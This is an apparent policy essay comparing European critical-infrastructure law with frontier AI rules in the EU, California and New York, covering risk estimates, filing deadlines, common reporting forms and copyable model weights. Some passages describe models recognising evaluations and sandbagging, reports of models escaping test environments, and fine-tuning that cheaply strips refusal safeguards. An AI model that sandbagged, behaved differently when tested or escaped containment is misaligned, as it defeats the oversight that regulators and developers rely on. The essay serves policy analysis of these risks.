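| Increase in the chance of success | 2 points | 10 points | 30 points | Uplift studies |
| Damage per successful attack | €0.5 million | €5 million | €50 million | Past attacks, insurance claims |
| Expected extra damage in a year | €4,000 | €10 million | €12 billion | |

In the middle case, 5% of 400 novices, or 20, get past the safeguards. If the model raises each one's chance of success by ten percentage points, it causes two extra successful attacks, costing €10 million in total. The high estimate is three million times the low one. The four quantities are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but even one of them can change the estimate a great deal. If the safeguards let through 20% of the novices and nothing else changes, the expected damage rises from €10 million to €40 million.

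The number of attempts is probably the hardest to estimate. The company can count suspicious requests, but not people who disguise their purpose or give up after one refusal. A student practising for a security course may also look much like an attacker.

Testers can measure how often known tricks defeat the safeguards, but they can't predict when someone will post a new trick online, which could raise that rate from 5% to 20% for everyone at once. An uplift study gives the best evidence on an attack's chance of success, but its simulated network may be better or worse defended than a real hospital's. Past attacks provide some figures for damage, but the average is uncertain because one exceptionally bad attack could cost more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

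The risk from an assistant also depends on what the attacker would do if it refused. If a rival's model would give the same help, removing the assistant would prevent little harm. But if every developer made that argument, each plan could show a small risk while the total remained large. Officials would need to know which alternatives each company had assumed.

Because the numbers are uncertain, the Code also accepts qualitative estimates. The company could call the risk "moderate", or rate it as unlikely but high-impact. Using a label may be more honest than giving a precise figure that nobody can support, but it hides which assumption matters most. The ranges in the table are crude, but they would let an official see that the result depends on safeguards and challenge the 5%.

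The company could avoid some of these difficulties by basing its risk tier on a test result. For instance, a model might reach the tier if it doubled novices' success rate on a specified set of simulated attacks. Reaching the tier could trigger closer monitoring and limit the strongest cyber functions to vetted users. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, offers sample wording in a safety framework template. One of the template's tiers covers models that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. A model could fall short of that tier and still help a novice considerably, so a developer that used the wording would need another tier for such models.

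The model report would then have to describe what could overturn the company's conclusion, such as a widely shared way around the safeguards or perhaps access to a new software tool.

### Why a pipeline is easier to analyse

Engineers at Baumgarten traced the explosion to a seal within days. An operator can learn from failures elsewhere because seals, valves and filters are used at many sites and most stay in service for years. A new frontier model has no operating record, and the previous model's record may be misleading because the new one can do more. Some failures may also never be discovered, because misuse is less obvious than a gas leak and a criminal who succeeds has no reason to disclose it.

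This lack of history makes the Code's requirement to estimate probability ambitious. According to AI Frontiers, developers usually compare test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the actual risk. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also judge that the chapter goes far beyond existing industry practice. Developers are therefore learning to make these estimates while they write the reports.

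Tests can understate what a model can do. A team may give the model too little time, leave out a useful tool or phrase the task badly, and a bug in the testing software can lower the score. After release, thousands of users may find better ways to use the model than a small team did in a month. The Code therefore requires elicitation, deliberate work to bring out a model's full abilities. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model, and must test it with tools that match those it is likely to have in real use.

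Other mistakes make a model look more capable than it is. The test answers may have been in its training data, so it reproduces them instead of solving the problem. A simulated network may lack the staff who could notice an intrusion on a real network and disconnect the machine. High scores on such tests could lead a company to restrict a harmless model that a hospital's security staff might have used to find weaknesses before an attacker did.

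Testing a model poses a further difficulty because, unlike a steel pipe in a pressure test, the model may recognise the test and behave differently. It might refuse a harmful request during the test and comply afterwards, or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of systemic risk, and requires developers to minimise the chance of deception in their tests.

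If a model can detect when it is being tested, a reassuring result can mean either that the model is safe or that it detected the test. Developers can make tests more realistic and give the model extra training to bring out abilities it may be hiding. They can also read the reasoning that some models write out before answering. That evidence may weaken over time, and the Code lists less legible reasoning as an example of a change developers should report. A larger safety margin helps with ordinary measurement error, but it is hard to know how large the margin should be when a model may be hiding an ability.

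### When the filings fall due

The ECI Directive allows one year for a security plan, and the CER Directive allows nine months for a risk assessment. Both deadlines suit equipment that will still be in place when the work is finished.

Under the AI rules, the dates depend on when the model is trained and released. Suppose a company's training run passes 10²⁵ operations on 1 March and the company plans to release the model on 1 June. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, by 15 March. It must approve its safety framework internally within four weeks of the notification, which means by 12 April if it notifies on 15 March, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office access to the approved framework within five business days. If testing takes 20 business days, it has to begin by early May. The model report is due on 1 June at the latest.

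Under the directive's one-year deadline, the company could have filed its first plan the following spring, when it might already have replaced the model. *Recital 114*, in the preamble to the AI Act, stresses the need to evaluate a model before it first goes on the market. At that point, the developer can still withhold the weights or delay the service.

But the AI Office may receive the report only on release day, so it has no guaranteed time to read it and object. It can also let a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must then provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. In the example, the AI Office might not see the full test results until about three weeks after the model's public release.

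The deadline also falls when commercial pressure makes careful analysis harder. A company that has booked computing power, told customers a release date and seen a rival release a better model will want the assessment to finish on schedule. Operators of gas hubs had fewer reasons to hurry. Repeated testing during development would ease the pressure, because the company could find most problems before the last month.

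After release, the developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. For a deliberate change, such as further training or access to new tools, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month.

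These rules could produce a lot of paperwork, since developers may adjust a commercial model almost every week. The Code requires updates only for material changes, but a series of small changes might add up to a material one. A developer would therefore need to compare the current version with the last one it assessed in full, not just the previous one.

### What California and New York require

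Two American states have adopted similar but lighter filing requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Their main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million.

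*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires each large developer to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summaries of the risk assessments and their results.

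New York's governor signed a frontier AI law in December 2025 that required annual outside audits and banned companies from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed both provisions in March 2026 and replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

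| Filing | EU (AI Act and Code) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Published, with permitted redactions | Published, with permitted redactions |
| Report on each model | Full report to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Public report with summaries of risk assessments | Public report with summaries of risk assessments |
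| Risks from internal use | Partly covered in the framework and model report | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Summary to the regulator, normally every three months |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
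| Registration | Notification of models above the compute threshold | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |

The public can see more of a company's framework under the state laws, but officials receive much more of the evidence under the Code. A California company can summarise its test results, whereas a signatory of the Code must supply the relevant results in full and explain how it obtained them. The state laws are stronger on internal use, because their quarterly summaries could reveal a danger in a model that the company uses for its own research and has never sold, if the company has assessed it.

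The risks covered are narrower too. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model providing expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. New York uses the same definition.

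The novice's attack on a hospital would probably fall outside this definition. The novice is directing the model, so there is human oversight, and damage of €5 million is far below the threshold. Hundreds of similar attacks would not count together, because each is a separate incident. Under the Code, the company would have to analyse how much its model helped such attackers, but it could leave such attacks out of its framework in California and New York. Neither state's definition separately lists harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four risks.

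### How standardised the filings are

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators noted that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law standardises only the subjects that companies must cover. Each company describes how it "approaches" them in whatever form it likes, and can put the required model information in a longer document of its own.

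The filings for California and New York should at least look alike. Another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) differs slightly in requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. New York's regulator could use those words to demand more than California does, although one document could satisfy both states.

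CSIS found that state and international rules up to June 2026 differ much more on which models, risks and degrees of harm they cover than on developers' basic duties. Even identical rules would not make two companies' results comparable, because each could run a different test and set its own threshold.

The Code is much more detailed but has the same weakness. Suppose three developers assess the novice scenario. One rates the risk as moderate, another calls it unlikely but high-impact, and the third estimates a 5–10% chance of €1 million to €10 million in damage. The Code allows all three formats, but the AI Office could not rank the models from these answers, even if every assessment were careful. Two companies might also both report that a model had reached "tier 2" even though one company's tier 2 was equivalent to the other's tier 3.

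Article 55 requires model evaluation to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two requirements can conflict, because the newest methods are often not yet standardised. The Code resolves this mostly in favour of the newest methods. It defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice, and lets companies use alternatives if they can justify them.

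Outsiders have few ways to check how much companies' practices vary. Companies send their full model reports to the AI Office in confidence and publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Published frameworks are easier to compare, but they describe what a company intends to do and may contain few results.

Official forms do exist for simpler information. The European Commission provides one for the Code's separate chapter on transparency, which developers use to document basic facts about a model. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the state's regulator decides the form of a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its addresses, certain owners and its contacts. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the state opened a portal for registration in November 2026. New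 York will therefore have uniform records of developers' identities before it has any on the potential dangers of their models.

### A common form for risk assessments

If developers all filled in the same form, their answers would be easier to compare than operators' plans were under the ECI Directive. Officials reading how each developer had tested the novice scenario might notice, for example, that none had tried a particular kind of tool.

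Companies might also benefit, because a developer could answer most questions once and send the same answers to Brussels, Sacramento and Albany. OpenAI wants Congress to write the state requirements into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). That would reduce duplication within the United States, but developers would still have to satisfy the EU.

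Regulators could also share the results more easily. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A regulator in another state would find such a report more useful if its sections and measurements were familiar.

A basic form would not be hard to produce. METR (2025) has released a public-domain template that follows the Code's main steps, from identifying risks to updating the model report. Officials can also develop common criteria for judging the content. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* offers such criteria for the model specification, the part of the report that describes how a developer intends its model to behave. It suggests comparing the specification with the company's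 advertising, safety framework and test results to find omissions.

The small number of developers weakens the case somewhat. In a statement on the EU AI Act website, the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. A capable team could read that many reports closely, whatever their format, but would still struggle to compare results from different tests.

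A more serious objection is that a form could lock in an immature method. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A form designed in early 2024, before OpenAI released o1, might have included almost no questions about the computing power a model uses while answering.

If every company has to report its score on the same test, developers have a reason to train their models to do well on it, and the score then reveals less about other tasks. A common test that misses an important ability would miss it at every company, while using different methods would make it more likely that someone finds it. Spain's experience with critical infrastructure shows that one office can set common contents for security plans, but not that doing so improves security.

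These objections apply mainly to standardizing the tests, and much less to standardizing how companies report them. A form could require every developer to state how long it tested the model, which tools the model had, how people performed on the same task and how the results changed without safeguards. It could ask for ranges in the same units but let each developer choose its method. Officials could add a few shared tests, keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. For the novice scenario, they would then have one directly comparable result along with each company's own evidence.

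The form would need frequent revision, so it should not be written into the legislation. The AI Office could issue it as guidance, and the drafting chairs have asked the office to keep supplementing the Code as the technology develops. New York's regulator has broad rulemaking power under the RAISE Act and can consider additional reporting requirements. Cooley notes that California's SB 53 gives its administering agency no similar power, so a compulsory form there would probably require new legislation.

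## Protecting a system and protecting people from it

Designers of a common form for AI risk assessments have to decide what developers should try to prevent. Security plans under the ECI Directive were meant to prevent interruptions. They protected useful assets from bombs, floods and faulty parts so that gas kept flowing and trains kept running. Most frontier AI regulation aims instead to protect the public from harm a model can cause while it is working.

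In 2007, governments dropped the category for hazardous assets, but even that category did not cover an asset that endangers people while working properly, as a capable AI model can. This mismatch would exist even if nobody could copy a model.

### One model, two questions

Officials assessing the hypothetical assistant with 40 million EU users could ask what would happen if it stopped working. They could also ask what would happen if someone misused it, or if it acted harmfully without anyone intending it to. This last kind of behavior has already occurred. CyberScoop reports that frontier models have escaped test environments and hacked live internet infrastructure.

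| | What if it stops? | What if someone misuses it or it acts harmfully? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to designate it | Many organisations depend on it and cannot easily switch | It has dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws |
| What needs protection | Data centres, power supply, network links | Hospitals, banks and other possible victims |
| Typical scenario | A fire closes the Irish data centre when the others have no spare capacity | A novice uses it to break into a hospital's computers |
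| Evidence | Records of outages, tests of backup systems | Adversarial testing, uplift studies |
| Measures | Spare servers, a second supplier, procedures for working without it | Refusals, monitoring, limits on access |
| Last resort | Restore the service as fast as possible | Switch the model off |

The answers can lead to different designations. If hospitals and ministries could switch to a rival within a day, officials would have little reason to designate the assistant for continuity, even if it was very good at hacking. If its abilities were modest but thousands of hospitals had no substitute, continuity would be the only reason to designate it.

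The two questions can also call for opposite measures. Suppose a new trick lets 20% of malicious novices past the assistant's safeguards, and the company considers taking the assistant offline for a day to fix the problem. On the invented figures used earlier, the outage would cost €30 million. With middle estimates for the other quantities, misuse would cost €40 million a year, or about €110,000 a day, so the shutdown would do far more harm than it prevented. With the high estimates, misuse would cost €12 billion a year, or about €33 million a day, which is slightly more than the cost of the outage. An official would need to read both the continuity plan and the misuse plan to judge the decision, because the shutdown counts as a failure in the first and a remedy in the second.

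Some measures both protect a system and protect people from it. If the company keeps an older, safer model ready to take over, it can switch off the main one and still serve its customers. If that cut the cost of a day's shutdown from €30 million to €5 million, the company could justify a shutdown on much weaker evidence of danger.

AI can be a component inside a power grid or waterworks, a service that society depends on in its own right, or a hazard to infrastructure that may not use AI at all. Each case raises different questions about who should have duties, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating the three as one.

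### A component inside critical infrastructure

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this category narrowly. A briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), identifies three conditions that a system must meet. It must be intended for use as a safety component, that use must be in one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a critical entity that a member state has identified under the CER Directive.

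The last condition makes a system's status depend on its user. Two water companies could buy the same AI pressure sensor, and it would be high-risk only at the company its government had identified. Because governments identify companies unevenly, European AI law also applies unevenly. If a government has identified none of its water companies, no AI system at those companies is high-risk under this heading, whatever would happen if it failed.

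A supplier may not know which of its customers are critical entities, because operators can keep their status confidential. The European Commission sees no need for operators to reveal it. An operator can require in its contract that the system meet the high-risk standards, and a supplier can choose to meet those standards for every customer.

A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. At the Baumgarten gas hub, a system that shut a valve when it detected a dangerous leak would probably qualify if Austria had identified the operator. An AI tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance does not qualify if separate safety systems work without it, because those systems could prevent the harm if the tool failed.

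The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure* draws very fine distinctions in its examples. A system that detects anomalies in a power grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because the Commission does not consider that a direct safety function. Camera and radar systems guarding the perimeter of an electricity site are high-risk, but software that monitors the grid's computer network for intruders is not. The Commission separates safety from cybersecurity, although an intruder on the network might also cause a blackout.

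The European Commission's companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). McCann FitzGerald notes that systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

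These rules would affect the assistant's developer only in particular cases. If an electricity company built the assistant into its shutdown procedures, the high-risk duties would fall on the electricity company and whoever supplied the finished system. Those duties would address the danger of a wrong instruction to the grid, but not criminal use of the same model elsewhere.

### A service that society depends on

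The American campaign to designate AI as critical infrastructure is mainly about dependence. It relies on a 2001 law under which an asset qualifies if its incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Like the European directive, this law defines critical infrastructure by the effect of losing it.

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In *The Invisible Backbone*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Kelly and Maksimov argue for adding another. They use a four-part test from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that coordinates much of the work of protecting these sectors. A sector must perform common functions for the economy, government or society, and its disruption must be debilitating. Existing rules must also leave important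 risks unmanaged, and the sector must benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

The case that AI companies need protection is fairly strong. Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. In the United States, a few specialised substations and large transformers serve the main clusters of data centres, and replacing a transformer can take months or years. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. Even a centre with power cannot serve anyone if an attacker cuts its fibre links, and much of the traffic passes through a few exchange points.

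Their evidence of dependence is weaker. In a 2024 survey, 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees used AI at least several times a week, but an employee who drafts letters with AI every day may manage well without it. Banks' reliance on AI to detect fraud is a better example, because the checks may be hard to replace at short notice. However, banks have used such systems for more than a decade, since well before today's general-purpose models, so this doesn't show that they depend on frontier developers.

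The US government has turned down similar requests. In 2024 the president left space systems and the bioeconomy off the list of critical infrastructure sectors. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. Kelly and Maksimov think AI avoids both objections, since no existing authority covers its risks at the necessary scale and the threats to it include the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data. The objection about space may still apply, because data centres, chips and cloud services are already closely linked to the information technology sector and AI is spreading through all the others.

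Former officials quoted by CyberScoop expect some form of designation but disagree with parts of the plan. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, thinks frontier models will eventually count as critical infrastructure, possibly within an existing sector such as information technology. He predicts that agencies will fight over which of them should lead. Kelly and Maksimov want CISA to lead, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have had larger roles in the Trump administration's AI policy.

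A new sector may also be unnecessary. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security launched ANCHOR-CI, a programme to convene companies and officials quickly when a cyber threat emerges. According to Hayden, it also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators to be designated eventually. But he doubts that officials can just add another sector and tell it to work like the rest, because the existing 16 work so differently.

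Designation would give AI companies a lead agency and subject them to federal rules on reporting cyber incidents. Kelly and Maksimov also want intelligence assessments for the industry, security standards, and extra attention for the most important companies. These measures would help a developer keep running and keep thieves out, but would do little about a dangerous model the developer itself released.

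Kelly and Maksimov begin with their main example, Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws could help attackers exploit hospitals and utilities before they install fixes. They also describe Mythos as a valuable target for foreign governments. Critical infrastructure policy is well suited to protecting the model from those governments, but it offers hospitals little protection from the model beyond a faster warning.

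### A hazard to infrastructure

A frontier model can endanger a bank that has never bought any AI. This is the main concern of the European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (June 2026). The Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned that frontier models can find software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out complete attacks automatically.

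The Board is particularly worried about time. When researchers find a flaw, they usually give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they make it public. Writing code to exploit a flaw used to take experts days or weeks, which gave defenders some time, but a frontier model can do it in minutes or hours. The models are also likely to find many more flaws.

A bank cannot safely install fixes without testing them first, because a bad update can itself stop payments. If 100 critical updates arrive each month and the bank can test only 20, it will have 80 waiting after one month and 240 after three. It must then either leave some flaws unpatched or install updates untested and risk an outage. A model that is working properly in one company's data centre can therefore cause a continuity problem at another company.

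The Board expects AI to strengthen defences too, but only gradually over the next few years, and thinks attackers are likely to benefit more in the meantime. It gives no example of a bank that has suffered the kind of attack it describes. Its warning is a forecast based on what the models can do, which is unavoidable if the aim is to act before the first serious attack.

The Board's definition of a frontier model covers advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect offensive or defensive cyber operations, regardless of how many users they have or where their servers are. The hypothetical hacking specialist with 50 partners would qualify, even though few people would notice if it stopped operating.

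The possible victims have to do most of the practical work. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, told them to produce plans for dealing with the new threats by 31 October 2026. A bank can install fixes faster and divide its network into separate parts, but it can't make the model less capable or decide who has access to it. The Board therefore wants a coordinated response that also involves AI providers, software companies, security firms and the people who maintain open-source software.

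Giving a hacking model only to selected partners keeps it away from most criminals, but also from other defenders. Most leading providers are outside the EU, so the Board wants European institutions to get timely access to new models. In the warning, it also objects to arrangements that favour certain institutions or countries. Adding partners would give more defenders access, but it would also increase the number of people who could misuse the model or be careless with it.

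### The Seveso Directive as a precedent

European law has long regulated hazards that spread from a company's site to its neighbours. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) covers industrial sites that hold dangerous substances. It is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town hit by a toxic cloud from a chemical plant in 1976. The directive aims to prevent major accidents and limit the damage to people and the environment, which is much closer to the purpose of frontier AI regulation than protecting the system itself.

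| | ECI Directive | Seveso III |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Governments agree that a failure would significantly affect at least two states | The quantity of dangerous substances at the site |
| Main danger | Loss of a service | Fire, explosion or toxic release |
| Operator's main document | Security plan, with no EU duty to file it | Safety report, filed with the authority |
| When it is due | Within a year of designation | Before a new site starts operating |
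| If the measures are seriously deficient | No sanction in the directive | The state must prohibit use of the site |
| Public information | Identity of the asset classified | Basic facts always available, and the safety report on request, with some exceptions |
| Other countries | Talks about designation, with a veto for the host | Information about possible accidents |

The thresholds come in two tiers. For one form of potassium nitrate, a chemical used in fertiliser, the European Union sets the lower tier at 1,250 tonnes and the upper at 5,000. Only upper-tier sites need a safety report. A site can also qualify by holding several substances, each below its own threshold. If it has 60% of the threshold quantity for one toxic substance and 50% for another, the total is 110% and the site is covered.

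The operator must show in the safety report that it has identified the possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures. It must also prepare an emergency plan for the site, and public authorities must normally prepare one for the surrounding area. Authorities also look for "domino effects", where an accident at one site could make an accident at a neighbouring site more likely or more serious. The operators of those sites must exchange information. If an accident could affect another country, the host state must give that country enough information to prepare.

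The regime operates on a much larger scale than the ECI Directive, which produced 94 designations. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) counts 11,059 sites in 2022, about 43% of them in the upper tier. On average, 96% of upper-tier sites had an external emergency plan or permission not to have one. Compliance was poorer for more demanding tasks, such as testing the plans. In 2022, authorities had not tested 21% of them in the previous three years, often because of the pandemic.

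According to EU Reporter, there were fewer than 22 major accidents a year on average between 2019 and 2022, or less than one for every 500 sites. This rate doesn't prove that the directive prevented accidents, since there is no comparison with similar sites outside the regime. But officials at least have a list of sites and a database of accidents to study, neither of which was available to those who evaluated the ECI Directive.

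Seveso III is in several ways a better model for AI regulation than the ECI Directive. Like the AI Act's compute threshold, its quantity thresholds let a company work out for itself whether the law applies, and no government can veto the result. The duties also apply to a company that holds a dangerous substance, whether or not it sells it. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a powerful model that a developer used only for its own research, which the AI Act may not cover.

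The timing is also better, because authorities must give their conclusions on the safety report before a new site begins operating, whereas the AI Office may receive a model report on the day of release. An AI version of the external emergency plan could also be useful. Before releasing a model unusually good at hacking, the developer would tell authorities what kinds of attack to expect, so that banks and hospitals could prepare.

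Under Seveso III, EU governments must also report smaller accidents, including those that cause at least €500,000 of property damage outside the site or damage across a border. The hypothetical attack on a hospital was far too small to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it would easily exceed the Seveso property threshold. The two thresholds serve different purposes, but the lower one lets officials learn from accidents that are serious but not catastrophic.

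The analogy is weaker for measuring hazard. A tonne of a given chemical is as dangerous next year as it is today, and chemists know how it burns and spreads, whereas training compute is a much rougher guide to danger. Adding up a company's small models could also mislead, since ten weak models do not necessarily amount to one dangerous model.

Accident scenarios are also harder to write. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes borrowing an engineering method for tracing how a complex system could become unsafe. It reports that AI developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. A Seveso-style report would therefore require methods that developers have yet to establish.

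Seveso III fits deliberate misuse even less well. It defines a major accident as the result of uncontrolled developments while a site is operating, which excludes someone who buys chemicals and builds a bomb at home. The directive is therefore a reasonable guide for regulating a model that escapes its test environment, but a poor one for preventing a novice from using an AI assistant to attack a hospital.

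Seveso III also shares some of the ECI Directive's limits. Both regimes attach duties to a place, and Seveso III depends on location even more because it deals with distances between sites and where people may build homes. The possible victims of an AI model could be anywhere, unlike the identifiable neighbours of a chemical plant. Operators need to review safety reports routinely only every five years, but must update them sooner after a major accident or before a significant modification. An AI developer might have to make these early updates every few months.

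The burden of proof may be the easiest part to transfer. A Seveso operator must be able to prove at any time that it has taken all necessary measures, and that obligation doesn't depend on tanks or distances. AI researchers have proposed something similar called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the technique formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case can cover misuse as well as accidents if someone can find convincing evidence.

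### If dependence on AI grows

Supporters of the infrastructure model can reply that continuity will matter more as organisations depend more on AI. A hospital that can do without an AI assistant this year may rely on it to run admissions in three years, after the staff who knew the old procedure have left. Kelly and Maksimov cite a review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military, which found that human oversight deteriorates when an automated system provides the answer. People who have stopped checking a system's work may also struggle to do that work themselves.

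The European Systemic Risk Board shares some of this concern. Besides the danger from hackers, it warns that the financial system is becoming dependent on a few AI providers, which depend in turn on cloud companies and widely used software. It adds that financial institutions struggle to track everywhere they use AI. A bank might therefore not learn how much it relies on a model until the model stops working.

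Models that are better at hacking could increase this dependence. If attackers can exploit a flaw within minutes, a bank may need AI to find and fix flaws at a similar speed. Suppose its provider then discovers that criminals are misusing the same model and withdraws it for a week. The withdrawal would protect some potential victims but leave the bank without part of its defence. Regulators would have to consider misuse and continuity of service together.

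This argument supports planning for outages, but it is a poor reason to choose dangerous models by how many people rely on them. The AI Act does not fully solve the continuity problem, because it defines systemic risk by high-impact capabilities, and a model without them can still become indispensable. Applying a test like DORA's to healthcare or public administration could identify the AI services that need a fallback, including those whose models are far from the frontier.

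## Why copyable software does not fit a regime built for fixed assets

Officials who regulate a gas hub or a chemical plant know where it is and who runs it. They may not know where an AI model is or who runs it, because its weights are files that people can copy. Stealing the weights gives a thief the model itself, whereas someone who stole the engineering drawings of the Baumgarten gas hub would still need years to build another.

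Copying is also quick. The model used earlier to illustrate the compute threshold had 200 billion parameters. If each takes one byte, the weights total 200 gigabytes. They fit on a memory stick and take about 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running the copy requires at least three AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and serving many users requires far more, but cloud companies rent such chips by the hour.

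### A model without a host country

Under the ECI Directive, the host state identified the asset, opened talks on designating it, could veto the designation and later checked that a security plan existed. This procedure worked only if the asset stayed where it was. A gas company can't move the Baumgarten gas hub from Austria to Slovakia to avoid Austrian rules, but an AI company can copy its weights to another country within an hour and delete the originals. If it publishes the weights, people in all 27 member states may have copies within days, and no government will have a list of who is running them.

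The AI Act deals with copyable software by regulating supply to the EU market, wherever the servers are. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this principle to several cases that copying makes possible. A developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is still the provider. If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU and a second company builds it into a product sold in the EU, the developer is normally still the provider. The second company becomes the provider only if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU.

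These rules suit companies that want European customers. But a licence that excludes Europe does not stop the software from working there. If a criminal in Lyon downloads the weights from a foreign website and uses them to attack a hospital, the criminal is not supplying a model to anyone. The attack therefore creates no new provider, and the original developer may have no European business to lose.

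### Which versions a designation covers

The Baumgarten gas hub remained the same asset when its operator installed a new filtering unit. Deciding what counts as the same AI model is harder because other people can alter their copies. They can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of data. They can also distil a model by training a new one on its answers, which passes on many of its abilities without anyone copying or altering the original weights.

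Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴. If the original has systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the extra duties and must notify the Commission.

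A company that modifies a model may have no way to find out or estimate how much computation the original took. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the company then becomes a provider when its modification uses a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Oddly, the limit can therefore depend on what the company knows. If the original took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that knows the figure can use about 1.7 × 10²⁵ before it becomes a provider, five times as much as a company that doesn't.

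A dangerous change to a model can take very little computation. Suppose someone fine-tunes the example model on 10 million tokens to make it stop refusing harmful requests. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ operations, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹, which is less than 1/300,000 of the limit. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, confirms that people with access to the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse such requests.

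The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a much smaller change had significantly altered the systemic risk. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines justify the limit partly by arguing that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. This implies that developers should anticipate smaller modifications, including attempts to strip out safeguards, in their own risk assessments.

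The table applies the guidelines to five descendants of the example model.

| Version | Who made it | Who has the extra duties |
|---|---|---|
| Later release from the same large training run | Original developer | Original developer |
| Version fine-tuned to write medical notes, using 0.01% of the original computation | Software company | Original developer, for the original model only |
| Version retrained with 40% of the original computation | Rival company | Rival company, for the new version |
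| New model trained on the original's answers, using 3 × 10²⁴ operations | Rival company | Nobody, unless the Commission designates it |
| Stolen copy with its safeguards removed, used in secret | Criminal group | Nobody the AI Office can supervise |

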